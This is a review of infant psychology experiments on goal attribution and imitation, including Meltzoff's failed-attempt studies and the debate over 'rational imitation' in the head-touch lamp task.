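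In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) raise two objections to the view that infants learn about goals from their own actions. First, if infants start out with only sensations of light, sound and movement, it is unclear how they recognise that their own actions have goals. Second, infants seem to understand actions they have never performed, such as jumping over a barrier.

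In 2019, Liu and colleagues tested 3-month-olds with no training. The infants watched a person reach over a barrier and touch a ball, which changed colour and made a sound. Once the barrier was gone, the infants expected her to reach directly. They had no such expectation if her hand had stopped short of the ball and the ball had lit up anyway. This suggests another explanation for the mittens results. The Velcro makes a toy move when an infant touches it, so the infant may have learned that touching things has effects.

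### What 3-month-olds can learn from watching

Woo and colleagues also thought that the younger infants in Woodward's test might have a good reason to look equally long at both test events. During habituation the hand always goes to the same toy in the same place, so what the infant has seen doesn't show whether the goal is the toy or the place. Older infants may have learned that people usually reach for objects. In the Bayesian terms used for inverse planning, they would have a strong prior that the goal is the toy, while 3-month-olds would give both goals about the same probability.

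If so, infants given better evidence should respond differently. Woo and colleagues showed 3-month-olds several kinds of habituation event, with 20 infants in the first experiment and 24 in each of the others. They then compared how long the infants looked at a reach for a different object and at a reach to a different place.

| What the infants saw during habituation | Mean looking at a different object (seconds) | Mean looking at a different place (seconds) |
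|---|---|---|
| Reaches for one object in one place | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Reaches for one object in two places | 13.2 | 9.5 |
| Reaches to one place for two objects | 7.3 | 13.2 |
| Reaches to one place for two objects, then new paths at test | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| A hand falling on one object in two places | 11.4 | 11.6 |

When the object stayed the same during habituation and the place varied, infants then looked longer at a change of object. When the place stayed the same, they looked longer at a change of place, even if the hand also took a new path. They distinguished these cases after no more than 14 habituation trials, without ever having worn mittens.

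An infant with no idea of goals would produce the results in the first four rows if it simply noticed what stayed constant and reacted when that changed. The case for goals therefore depends heavily on the last row. In both the second and last rows, the object was equally constant and changed colour when the hand touched it. But in the last row, the actor looked away and let his arm fall, so that the back of his hand landed on the object, and infants no longer distinguished the two test events.

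That experiment changed where the actor looked, how his arm moved and which side of his hand touched the object all at once, and Woo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which change mattered. The pandemic also forced them to move from the laboratory to video calls after the first experiment, with a different actor and setting, but they found no sign in additional analyses that the new habituation procedure caused the difference.

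### Cues that an action has a goal

Infants also attribute goals to things that don't resemble hands, including boxes and animated shapes. They can't learn about these directly from their own reaching, so they must use something else to decide what counts as an agent. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, contrasts accounts based on motion cues with the view that infants reason about actions teleologically.

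Self-propulsion may not be a necessary cue, even though a box that starts moving by itself looks more like an agent than one that somebody has pushed. In *Twelve-month-old infants rationally attribute goals to inanimate objects*, 48 infants watched a circle move towards a toy. Some saw it start by itself and others saw a rod launch it, but it moved in the same way afterwards. Infants' interest recovered at test in both conditions, so the researchers concluded that infants can attribute a goal to an object based on how it behaves.

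An action's effects also influence whether infants attribute a goal to it. Sirois and colleagues describe work by Király's group in which 6-month-olds attributed a goal to a push with the back of the hand, although Woodward's infants had not attributed one to a mere touch. The 6-month-olds needed extra evidence, such as seeing the hand reach the same end in different ways or seeing an obvious change in the object. Familiarity therefore seems to reduce the evidence infants need, but they can still attribute goals to unfamiliar actions.

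Experiments with untrained 3-month-olds make it hard to maintain the strongest version of the motor account, which holds that infants see no goals in reaches until they can reach. A weaker version, in which practice could teach infants which goals are likely for a given action or make them notice effects they had missed, fits better. Infants trained with mittens sometimes form expectations only about the objects they have practised on, and only when the actor wears similar mittens. That would be odd if the training had given them a general idea of what a goal is.

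### When infants follow the path

A weakness of Woodward's test is that the new toy is always in the old place after the swap. An infant who likes to watch the place where something has been happening could look longer at a reach for the new toy without caring about the toy.

Sirois and colleagues separated the effects of toy and path by showing thirty 9-month-olds all four combinations of old and new toy with old and new path. If the infants had seen the toy as the goal, they should have looked longer whenever the hand reached for the new toy, wherever it was. Total looking time did not differ reliably between the combinations. Without the five infants who had reached the limit of 20 habituation trials, the averages for the four combinations ranged from 5.3 to 5.8 seconds.

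Eye-tracking showed that the infants had learned about the hand's path. In the first second of the hand's movement, they tended to look towards the side where it had gone during habituation. When the hand took the familiar path, they spent more time looking at that side, whichever toy was there.

The researchers had also measured the infants' pupils, which widen with mental effort and respond soon after an event. They gave the recordings to seven teams that used different methods of analysis. Two teams found no significant effects, and the other five reported different patterns. The teams had chosen different baseline periods and different rules for excluding trials or infants. Since researchers could reach different conclusions from the same data by making ordinary choices, the disagreement is better evidence about pupil measurements than about how infants understand goals.

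Thirty infants are too few to overturn the earlier findings, especially when another 32 started the experiment but did not contribute data. The procedure also differed from Woodward's, because each infant saw each test event once instead of three times and the hand started from the middle instead of the side. Sirois and colleagues checked whether showing four different events had hidden an effect by analysing only the first event each infant saw, and again found none. With only seven or eight infants for each event, this check could easily have missed a real difference. Even so, showing all four combinations is a better test of what infants are responding to, and other laboratories should repeat it with more infants.

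Anticipation poses a more serious problem, because an infant who looks at the goal before the hand arrives has made a prediction. Cannon and Woodward (2012) showed infants a hand that stopped just before it reached either toy, and reported that infants looked towards the toy it had reached for earlier. Ganglmayer and colleagues (2019) tested anticipation in several laboratories. According to Sirois and colleagues, infants seemed to anticipate the path instead of the goal, and a direct replication of the 2012 experiment did not reproduce its result.

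Infants may still understand the goal once the action has finished. Csibra and Gergely describe teleological reasoning as slow, so a reach may be over before an infant has worked out where it should end. But if this is right, the looking-time results are weaker evidence of prediction than they first appeared.

### Predictive gaze without a concept of goals

In other experiments, infants do look ahead to the object. *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions* (Theuer, Koch and colleagues, 2024) summarises when this begins. Infants start to look ahead at around 7 months if a hand grasps and lifts the object, at around 11 months if a mechanical claw grasps and lifts it or a hand only grasps it, and at around 18 months if a claw only grasps it.

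A 2021 computer model by Christian Gumbsch and colleagues produced this kind of gaze without being programmed to look for goals. It learned the statistics of events and then looked towards their likely outcomes. Sirois and colleagues cite it as evidence that infants could learn to anticipate goals before they have any concept of a goal.

The 2024 model succeeds that one. It learns from a simulated actor and object how four types of event start, unfold and end: the actor reaches for the object, carries it, moves randomly, or stays still. At each moment the model directs its gaze to where looking should reduce its uncertainty the most. Since a reach ends at the object, looking there early is a good way to find out what will happen next. If the actor then lifts the object, the model revises its estimate of how agent-like the actor is. This helps explain why infants look ahead earlier when an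 action has a visible effect.

Theuer and colleagues report that the model reproduces the order in which infants' predictive gaze develops. During training, however, the researchers labelled each event by type, and one type was a reach that ends in a grasp. These labels divided the stream of movement at the point where the actor gets what it was reaching for. An infant has no such labels and would have to find those divisions some other way.

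The model gives us less reason to conclude from an infant's early glance that the infant has a concept of goals. It doesn't explain the experiments with jumps, because its simulated world has no barriers and it never has to compare an efficient route with an inefficient one.

### Helping and conflict

Some experiments test how infants interpret one agent's goal when another agent intervenes. In a well-known 2007 experiment, infants watched a character try and fail to climb a hill. A helper pushed it up, and a hinderer pushed it down. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred the helper when given a choice between the two.

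ManyBabies, a collaboration in which many laboratories run the same experiment, repeated this one. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025) report in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* that 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. The helper was chosen by 49.34% of infants. In a comparison condition where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other.

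This is strong evidence against the preference in this design, but it bears only indirectly on goal attribution. To choose the helper, an infant has to recognise that the climber wants to reach the top and that the push helps. The infant must then like the helper for it, remember which character it was and reach for it. An infant who understood the climber's goal but had no preference would choose at random. But the result does remove some support for the claim that infants understand actions they can't perform, because Woo and colleagues had cited the hill experiments as evidence for it.

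A more recent study of helping, *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2025), included a separate test of whether infants had understood the goal. It defines helping as acting to raise another agent's utility, by lowering its costs or increasing its rewards. In the study, 12-month-olds watched a yellow circle take a long route to a strawberry. When a green square was present, the square removed an obstacle, which let the circle take a shorter route.

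In one experiment, the square then opened either a door that gave the circle a short path or a door that gave it a longer one. Both doors took the square the same effort to open. Infants looked for an average of 17.8 seconds when the square opened the more useful door and 20.8 seconds when it opened the other, a difference too small to be informative. In another experiment, the square moved either an obstacle that was in the circle's way or one that was not. Infants looked for almost the same time in both cases, 16.4 and 15.9 seconds respectively.

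The control experiment used the same familiarisation events as the second experiment, but varied what the circle did after the square had cleared its path. Infants looked for 10.0 seconds when the circle went straight to the strawberry and 17.3 seconds when it made an unnecessary detour. The Bayes factor was about 324, meaning the data were about 324 times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none. These infants expected the circle to be efficient, so a failure to understand its goal is unlikely to explain infants' lack of expectations about the square. The control, which tested 24 infants, also gives recent support to the 1995 finding about efficient action.

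Infants may also use goals to work out how many agents there are. In *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction*, Mascaro and Kovács (2026) showed 9-month-olds two gloved hands while a screen hid whoever they belonged to. One hand collected three blocks and reached for a fourth, but the other grabbed its wrist. The screen then rose to reveal either one person or two. For a baseline, the researchers edited the fourth block out of the film, so the hands moved in the same way but with much less sign of a thwarted goal.

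How long infants looked at one person compared with two people depended on whether the block had been there. Mascaro and Kovács conclude that infants don't expect a single person to obstruct her own goal. Each condition had only 16 infants, and the effect was only just statistically significant by the usual standard. One of the researchers timed the looks while knowing which condition each infant was in, but a second coder who didn't know the hypotheses timed half of the recordings and agreed closely.

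## How children copy unfinished and accidental actions

Looking-time experiments don't show whether infants use goals to decide what to copy. Seeing an infant copy a successful action doesn't show this either, because the demonstrator's goal and the result are the same. If an adult drops a string of beads into a cup and the infant does the same, she may have adopted the adult's goal or only reproduced the result she saw.

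Copying results and copying goals lead to different behaviour when an adult's action goes wrong. If an adult tries to drop beads into a cup but misses, an infant who copies results should leave the beads on the table, while an infant who copies goals should put them in the cup. If the adult knocks the beads into the cup by accident, an infant who copies results should put them in the cup, but an infant who copies goals has no particular reason to do so.

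### Finishing what the adult could not

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-olds with five objects from his own laboratory, so that no child could have seen them before. The objects were a set of beads with a cylinder, a dumbbell that came apart with a hard pull, a box with a buzzer that a stick could set off, a loop that hung on a prong, and a plastic square with a hole that fitted over a peg.

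Ten children saw an experimenter complete each act three times. Another ten saw him try and fail three times. For example, his hand slipped off the dumbbell, or the beads fell outside the cylinder. He showed no disappointment in his face or words, and he missed in a different way each time, so that the misses didn't form a sequence leading towards the goal. Ten more saw no demonstration. The last ten watched him handle the objects for just as long in other ways, such as pressing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. Every child then had 20 seconds with each object.

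Children who had seen only failures completed 80% of the acts, and those who had seen successes completed 76%. The control groups completed 24% when they had seen no demonstration and 20% when they had seen the objects handled in other ways. The children who had seen failures didn't need much trial and error. They took about 5 seconds on average to complete an act, compared with 4 seconds after a successful demonstration. Sometimes a child's own hands slipped off the dumbbell, just as the adult's had. These children immediately pulled harder, which suggests they weren't trying to copy the slip.

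The children could copy an odd movement when the adult did nothing else with the object. Nine of the ten children who had watched the adult handle the object in another way copied at least one of those acts, while only two of the other 30 children produced any of them.

In a second experiment, 60 children saw either a woman's hand or a pair of mechanical pincers slip off the dumbbell. The pincers made much the same movements as the hand, and the children watched both closely. Afterwards, 60% of those who had seen the woman pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had seen the machine. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds explain the behaviour of people, but not of things, in terms of goals.

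However, no child saw the machine succeed, so the children might have ignored it even if it had pulled the dumbbell apart. Children may also complete the unfinished acts of some non-human agents. *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, 2006) cites a 2001 study by Johnson, Booth and O'Hearn that extended the unfinished-act result to 15-month-olds, using a non-human agent.

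Even in Meltzoff's interpretation, the children may have understood that the action had a goal without attributing a mental state to the adult. He doubted that they considered any plan the adult had formed before acting.

### Do the objects give the answer away?

The children may have worked out what the objects were for without considering what the adult wanted. A cylinder, for example, is an obvious place to put beads. Psychologists call the uses that an object makes possible its affordances. The adult's handling may also have drawn the children's attention to the relevant parts, an effect called stimulus enhancement.

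Meltzoff's control groups rule out the simplest versions of this objection, because children completed few of the acts after seeing only the objects or watching an adult handle them. But the handling did not closely match the failed attempts. In the control condition the beads landed 10 centimetres from the cylinder, while in two of the three failed attempts they reached its rim. Children who saw the failed attempts may therefore have learned more about which parts fit together.

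Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, repeated the procedure with copies of the five objects and added two conditions. In the first, infants saw each object in its starting state and then, after the experimenter had performed the act behind a screen, in its finished state. The exception was the box, where they heard the buzzer instead of seeing the finished state. In the second, the experimenter held the relevant parts about a centimetre apart for 10 seconds and then put them back. The dumbbell's parts start out joined, so he just held it still. Each group had 10 infants. The table gives the percentage of acts that infants completed within 20 seconds, alongside Meltzoff's figures.

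| What the infants saw | 1995 experiment, 18 months | 2002, first experiment, 19 months | 2002, second experiment, 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complete act | 76 | 76 | 70 |
| Failed attempts | 80 | 54 | 44 |
| The start and the finish, with the act hidden | not tested | 48 | 39 |
| The parts held close together | not tested | not tested | 48 |
| Unrelated handling | 20 | 25 | not tested |
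| No demonstration | 24 | not tested | not tested |

Infants who had seen failed attempts did not complete significantly more acts than infants in either of the new conditions. Huang and colleagues also found that, after a complete demonstration, infants performed the target act first in about 60% of trials in both experiments. After failed attempts, they did so in only 32% and 24% of trials, no more than the new conditions could account for. The researchers ask why these infants usually did something else first if they had understood the goal.

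The infants may have known the goal but needed a try or two because they had never seen the movement that achieves it. An infant's first action is a good measure of whether she has copied a movement, but an infant who uses her own means to reach a goal may explore before she succeeds.

The similar percentages are also weaker evidence than they look. The first experiment had 10 infants per group, and the infants varied widely, so its figures of 54% and 48% are compatible with a true gap of about 30 percentage points. The hidden-act group didn't differ significantly from the unrelated-handling group either, so the experiment doesn't clearly show which of these two comparison groups it was closer to.

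The two new conditions test different things. Infants in the hidden-act condition saw or heard the finished result, so their success shows that infants can reproduce a result by their own means. Some pressed the buzzer with a finger because they had never seen the stick touch it. Their success can't explain how infants in the failed-attempt condition knew of a result that nobody had shown them.

Holding the parts close together is the better control because it shows neither the result nor a failed attempt. But an adult who holds beads above a cylinder for 10 seconds looks very much like someone about to drop them in. Huang and colleagues showed each display only once so that it would look less like repeated trying, but infants may still have seen a goal in it. The researchers also point out that moving the parts into position could have shown infants where the parts belonged.

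They also argue that infants who copy intended actions should have copied the adult in the unrelated-handling condition, because he meant to do exactly what he did. In their first experiment, only 6% of infants' first actions copied his, which suggests that infants reproduced whatever actions the objects lent themselves to. However, the children Meltzoff tested copied an average of 2.6 of the five odd acts. He counted acts at any time in the 20 seconds, not just first actions, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the results support opposite conclusions about whether toddlers copy deliberate acts that the objects don't lend themselves to.

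The test with the mechanical pincers seems to be direct evidence against the objection, since the dumbbell and its movement were similar whether the machine or the woman handled it, but Meltzoff used the machine with only one of the five objects. In later experiments, infants who saw objects move without anyone handling them completed the act about as often as infants who had seen a person fail.

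Bellagamba, Laghi and colleagues (2012), in *Re-enactment of intended acts from a video presentation*, found that 18- and 24-month-olds seldom completed failed acts they had watched on video. Video keeps everything in the scene except the live demonstrator, which suggests that seeing the right parts move together isn't enough. However, young children learn less from video in general, so this result isn't specific evidence that they understand goals.

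### Keeping the objects the same

The objection is weaker when researchers keep the objects the same and vary only what the adult appears to want. In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) showed 20 infants two-step actions on objects, each of which produced an interesting result. The adult followed some actions with "There!", as if she had meant them, and others with "Woops!". When the infants then had a chance to produce the result themselves, they copied almost twice as many of the intentional actions as the accidental ones.

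The accidental actions are better evidence than the unfinished ones that infants copy selectively, because the infants saw the accidental actions in full and had no missing result to work out. An interesting result was available either way. However, an infant who has often heard "Woops!" when something spills may avoid whatever action came before the word, without considering what the adult was trying to do.

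In *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn*, Fagard, Rat-Fischer and colleagues (2016) review their experiments on infants who could reach a rake but not a toy lying to one side of it. The task included a control for attention. Before 18 months, an ordinary demonstration made no difference. The researchers suspected that infants did not understand the adult's goal.

They tested seventy 16-month-olds in five groups. In the first, the adult stretched her arm towards a toy car, said, "I can't get it", and then fetched it with the rake. In the second, she only fetched it with the rake. In the third, a hidden magnet moved the car before the demonstration, to draw attention to the car without revealing a goal. In the fourth, the adult stretched her arm towards an empty place, so that infants saw the extra arm movement. The fifth group saw no demonstration.

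Infants used the rake on the toy more after seeing the adult reach for the car than in any other condition. Neither extra attention to the car nor an extra arm movement is likely to explain this. The experiment shows that knowing the goal helps infants learn an unfamiliar means. It doesn't show that they could have inferred the result from a failure, because every infant who saw a demonstration saw the retrieval succeed.

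### When a goal displaces the movement

Children's mistakes in copying can also reveal what they take the goal to be. In 2000 Harold Bekkering, Andreas Wohlschläger and Merideth Gattis asked preschool children to copy an adult who touched one ear or the other, sometimes by reaching across her body. The children usually touched the correct ear but tended to use the hand on the same side instead of reaching across. This tendency disappeared when the adult touched only one ear throughout.

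The researchers propose that children rank the parts of an action as goals. When there are two ears to choose between, children give priority to the choice of ear and neglect which hand was used. When there is only one, the choice of hand can become the goal. The researchers found the same contrast in a task on a table. Children reached for the correct one of two dots but preferred to use the nearer hand, and this preference disappeared when there were no dots. Fagard and colleagues cite this among the evidence that young children copy the means when the setting makes the goal less clear.

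Malinda Carpenter, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello reported something similar in much younger children in 2005. An adult made a toy mouse hop or slide across a mat, with sound effects. When the mouse ended up at a little house, 12- and 18-month-olds usually just put it in the house. When there was no house, they copied how the mouse moved. Schwier and colleagues describe the infants as copying an action when it is an end in itself and leaving it out when it is a means to something else.

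Children might reproduce the result of an action but not the movement simply because movements are hard to copy. Jones (2012), in *Human Toddlers' Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors*, showed 160 children aged 14 to 31 months an adult who bent her arm and hit a plastic cup with her elbow. All but two of the children did something with the cup, but few of those under 2 bent their arm as the adult had. The younger ones typically just hit the cup. Almost all the children who knew the word "elbow" copied both movements, and very few of the others did, which suggests that children's knowledge of their own bodies affects whether they copy a movement.

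Difficulty can't fully explain the ear and mouse results, because preschoolers used the correct hand when only one ear was involved, and infants made the mouse hop when there was no house. But the objection that children respond to the objects rather than the adult's goal applies more strongly to these studies than to the study of accidents. The house supplied a goal, but it was also an attractive place to put a mouse, and a dot on a bare table catches the eye. A child could put the mouse in the house or reach for the dot without considering what the adult wanted.

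### Unwilling or unable

Infants who can't yet copy much may still respond differently to two failures with the same result. Tanya Behne and colleagues (2005) had an adult hand toys to infants one after another. Sometimes the infant didn't get the toy because the adult was unwilling to give it up, and teased the infant with it or played with it herself. At other times she tried to hand it over but couldn't, for example because she accidentally dropped it.

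At 9, 12 and 18 months, infants were more impatient with the unwilling adult, reaching for the toy or looking away more than when she was trying to hand it over. Six-month-olds showed no such difference, although looking-time experiments suggest that infants of that age have some grasp of goals.

In both cases the infant wanted the toy and didn't get it, so neither the toy nor the result can explain the difference. The infants also didn't have to imagine an unseen result or perform a difficult movement. But the adult behaved differently in the two cases, so infants may have learned that teasing is annoying without working out what she intended. Using several kinds of refusal and accident makes this less likely, because infants would have to have learned about each one. Researchers have run versions of the same test with animals.

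### Why 12-month-olds seldom finish the act

Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999) repeated Meltzoff's experiment in *Re-enacting intended acts*. The 18-month-olds again completed the failed acts, in 72% of trials according to Huang and colleagues, but the 12-month-olds seldom did. Infants of both ages copied more when they saw the whole action and its result than when they saw only the result. Infants who saw only the result never saw the objects' starting state, so Huang and colleagues showed it in their own version of that condition.

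Infants understand something about goals by 12 months, since they distinguish between the conditions in both the mouse and the unwilling-adult experiments. Schwier and colleagues suggest that the unfinished-act task is harder because infants must first imagine a result that nobody has achieved and then produce it themselves.

If copying depends on identifying the goal, infants who predict the goal sooner should be more likely to copy. Sieber, Czarnomski and colleagues (2025) tested this with 104 infants aged 12 months in *The Relation Between Goal-Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation*. An adult sitting opposite the infant took a hat off a toy pig and put it back on, four times, at a natural speed. Eye tracking showed that infants looked at the top of the pig's head an average of 288 milliseconds before the hat arrived.

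After a 15-minute delay, infants received the pig with its hat on. Only 18 took the hat off and then put it back, or at least touched it to the pig's head. During the demonstration, these 18 had looked ahead by an average of 493 milliseconds, compared with 245 for the rest. They had also scored higher on a standard test of cognitive development, averaging 87 against 77. Once the researchers controlled for these scores, gaze no longer reliably predicted who would copy.

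The infants who didn't put the hat back had also looked ahead, so predicting where an action will end isn't enough to make an infant copy it. An early look could reflect a memory of where the hat belonged, because the pig was wearing it when infants first saw the pig. The researchers also counted looks that began before the hat moved. With one task and only 18 infants who copied the action, they could easily have missed a modest link between gaze and copying.

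## The head-touch experiments and the dispute over them

Most of the argument about rational imitation is about a single task, the one that the numerical lamp example borrowed.

Andrew Meltzoff introduced the task in 1988 to study memory. Fourteen-month-olds watched an adult lean forward and light up a box by touching it with her forehead. They weren't allowed to handle the box until a week later, when eight of the 12 touched it with their heads. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, note that this was the only one of Meltzoff's six tasks that no infant in the control groups performed spontaneously.

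Meltzoff concluded that infants distinguish an adult's goal from her means and copy the means too. But looking-time experiments suggest that one-year-olds expect other agents to act efficiently. If infants apply the same standard to themselves, those in Meltzoff's experiment should have used their hands instead of their heads.

### Free hands and occupied hands

In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (2002), Gergely, Bekkering and Király proposed that the infants had noticed the adult's hands were free and inferred that using her head had some advantage. They tested this with 27 infants aged 14 months. The adult asked for a blanket, then either let it hang from her shoulders with her hands in view or pretended to be freezing and held it closed with both hands. In both conditions she lit the lamp with her forehead three times. A week later, the infants had 20 seconds with the lamp. The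 researchers counted a head touch if an infant's head came within 10 centimetres of the lamp.

Nine of the 13 infants (69%) who had seen free hands copied the head touch, compared with three of the 14 (21%) who had seen occupied hands. *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2001), an earlier account of the experiment, gives 75% and 27%. Those percentages don't match any whole number of infants in groups of 13 and 14, but its other counts agree with the later figures.

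Forgetting seems unlikely to explain why so few infants in the occupied-hands group copied the head touch. Of the 11 who didn't, six pointed at the adult, often smiling or giggling, as if they remembered what she had done.

Every infant in both groups also pressed the lamp by hand. Nine of the 12 who copied the head touch had first lit the lamp by hand. Not knowing another way to light it therefore doesn't explain why the infants used their heads. Gergely and colleagues suggested that the infants might have been reminding the adult of her funny action, or trying to discover what advantage it had.

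### Younger infants and a different constraint

Schwier and colleagues tested the same idea with thirty-two 12-month-olds, using a task without a lamp or blanket. An adult walked a toy dog up to a house and made it jump in through the chimney. The door was locked for half the infants and wide open for the rest. When the infants had their turn, the door was always open.

Of the infants who had seen the dog ignore an open door, 81% used the chimney at least once, compared with 44% of those who had seen a locked door. The difference came mainly from the second of two trials and was not reliable in the first. A simpler explanation is that infants who had seen the door locked may have been drawn to the open door because it was new to them.

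Norbert Zmyj and colleagues used the lamp task again in 2009 and found selective copying at 12 months but not at 9 months. According to Heimann and colleagues, the 12-month-olds copied selectively only when the adult's hands were tied to the table, not when they were just covered. Other researchers adapted the task for chimpanzees and dogs.

By then, psychologists widely accepted that infants copy rationally. The table lists that explanation and three competing ones, each with a prediction that helps distinguish it from the others.

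| Explanation | When infants copy the head touch | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Rational imitation | When the adult could have used her hands | Copying stays low if infants see for longer that her hands are occupied |
| Motor resonance | When her posture matches the one they would need | Copying is high if her hands rest on the table, even with a ball in each |
| Distraction | When nothing draws their attention away from her head | Copying is high despite occupied hands once infants are used to the blanket |
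| Natural pedagogy | When she shows them the action as something to learn and her situation doesn't explain it | Free and occupied hands make no difference if she ignores the infant |

### Motor resonance

In 2011 Markus Paulus and colleagues, including Harold Bekkering from the original team, proposed that copying depends on how well an observed movement matches the infant's own. They had noticed that infants who touch the lamp with their heads put their hands on the table for balance. An adult with free hands does the same, but an adult holding a blanket doesn't.

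Watching an action activates people's motor systems, and this activity, called motor resonance, is stronger when they can perform the action themselves. In *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?*, Paulus (2012) argues that infants in the lamp experiment copy the adult with free hands more because watching that adult produces more motor resonance. In this account, infants don't have to consider what else the adult could have done.

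Paulus's group tested this by adding three conditions to the original two. In the new conditions, the adult held her hands in the air, let them hang free under the blanket, which was fastened by a large button, or rested each hand on a ball on the table. An infant who reasons about the adult's options should copy her when her hands are in the air, because she could easily lower one. But infants copied her most often in the two conditions where her hands were on the table, with or without balls. In a later experiment, the researchers mounted the lamp so that infants could lean towards it without supporting themselves, and the difference between conditions disappeared.

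In one demonstration from a second set of experiments, the adult first pressed the lamp by hand and nothing happened, then succeeded with her head. Using the head was clearly sensible here, yet fewer infants copied it than in the original free-hands condition. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) reply in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that the adult was again wearing the buttoned blanket. Infants may not know what a button does, and may have thought her hidden hands were busy. The lamp was also switched off when infants received it, so those who tried a hand first may have decided it was broken.

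Their doubts about the procedure are reasonable, but their other reply is weaker. They argue that rational imitation makes no clear prediction here because using the hand fails for both adult and infant. However, Gergely and colleagues had written in 2001 that infants should copy a sensible action when their own constraints resemble the adult's. The commentary also doesn't discuss the conditions with raised hands and balls, which are harder to reconcile with rational imitation, although an adult holding a ball can let go of it.

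Motor resonance does not easily account for the toy dog results. The adult moved the dog in exactly the same way whether the door was locked or open, so a difference in her posture can't explain why infants used the chimney more in one condition than in the other.

### Distraction by the blanket

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the unusual sight of an adult wrapped up to the neck in a blanket drew infants' attention away from the adult's head. They tested 58 infants, some in the two original conditions and some in two new ones.

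In the first new condition, the adult wrapped herself in a blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up and played ball with the infant without using her hands. By the time she lit the lamp, the infant was used to the blanket. If infants reason about constraints, the warm-up should have made it even clearer that her hands were occupied. In the second condition, her hands were free, but she put two boxes with red smiley faces on the table as a distraction.

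| What the infants saw | Infants who copied the head touch |
|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Hands occupied | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Hands occupied, blanket already familiar | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Hands free, smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 (53%) |

The condition with the familiar blanket provides the stronger evidence. Infants copied the head touch significantly more often than in the original occupied-hands condition, which is the opposite of what rational imitation predicts. The result also counts against motor resonance, because the adult's hands were still under the blanket and not on the table.

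The effect of the smiley faces was less certain, because copying with them on the table didn't differ reliably from either original condition. Beisert and colleagues did find a significant trend from free hands through smiley faces to occupied hands, but the free-hands and occupied-hands conditions already differed from each other. The Max Planck Society nevertheless told the public in *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* (2012) that copying had "dropped considerably" and that rational thinking "can be ruled out".

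That claim is too strong for an experiment with about 15 infants in each group. An adult who spends several minutes kicking a ball while holding a blanket closed might also look like someone who prefers not to use her hands, since she could have put the blanket down to play. An infant who saw her this way would have some reason to treat the head touch as a choice.

Distraction can also be a rather flexible explanation. To explain Paulus's results, Beisert and colleagues suggest that raised hands and a buttoned blanket are distracting, but that balls are not once the adult has stopped playing with them. They may be right, but they judged what was distracting after seeing the results. Measuring where infants look during the demonstration would be a better test.

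### Natural pedagogy

Two of the original researchers also came to doubt their first explanation. In *Beyond rational imitation* (2013), Király, Csibra and Gergely argued that almost any result would fit it. Infants who didn't copy the head touch were taken to be reasoning about efficiency, and so were infants who did, because they must have assumed some hidden advantage. This is a fair objection to the explanation of why infants go on to use their heads after a hand has worked. It is a little hard on the 2002 paper, which did make a prediction about the difference between conditions that could have failed.

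Their alternative draws on natural pedagogy, Csibra and Gergely's theory of how people pass on knowledge that learners couldn't work out for themselves. When an adult makes eye contact, calls an infant's name or uses baby talk, the infant expects to learn something new and relevant. Psychologists call these signals ostensive. Many customs are inefficient, such as eating with cutlery when fingers would do, so a child who copied only efficient actions would never learn them.

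According to the theory, infants who watch the lamp demonstration learn a small hierarchy of goals. The final goal is to light the lamp, and touching it is the means. If the adult's hands are occupied, her situation explains why she used her head, and there is nothing more to learn. If her hands are free, efficiency can't explain her choice, so infants add a further goal, that one *ought* to touch the lamp with the head. They can then light the lamp with a hand and satisfy the added goal with the head, which would explain why so many do both.

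If this is right, the difference between free and occupied hands should depend on communication. Király and colleagues tested 69 infants aged 14 months. For about half, the adult sat opposite, called the infant's name and made eye contact between head touches. The others played on the floor with a parent while the adult came in, ignored them and used the lamp about 2 metres away. She got their attention with a buzzer, and a hidden light signalled to her when they were watching.

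When the adult communicated with the infants, 11 of 17 copied the adult whose hands were free, and 4 of 17 copied the adult whose hands were occupied. Without communication, the two conditions didn't differ reliably. This is a problem for both simpler explanations, because the effects of posture and the blanket shouldn't depend on whether the adult greets the infant.

The researchers conclude that infants reproduced the odd action only after a communicative demonstration, but by their own counts, many infants seem to have copied it without one. Of the 28 infants who made a head touch, 15 were in the communicative groups and 13 were among the 35 infants whom the adult had ignored. That is 37% of the ignored infants, far above the rate in most groups that have seen no demonstration. Communication still seems to have affected when infants copied.

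The two situations also differed in other ways. Infants in the second were further away, had a parent to play with and didn't meet the demonstrator again when they tried the lamp. A second experiment tested whether her presence mattered. She communicated with every infant, and a week later copying was about as common when she was absent as when she was present, so infants weren't simply trying to please her. A third group saw her stop 2 centimetres short of the lamp, which stayed dark, and copied her much less. Ostensive signals alone are therefore not enough to make infants copy a pointless movement.

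Király and colleagues also looked at which part of the head infants used. Only three of the 28 first touched the lamp with the forehead, as the adult had. Ten used the mouth, four the nose and three a cheek, while eight came close without touching it. The researchers see this as evidence that the infants had a goal of touching the lamp with the head, rather than automatically copying the adult's movements. However, 14-month-olds put many things to their mouths, so some of the ten who used the mouth may just have been exploring.

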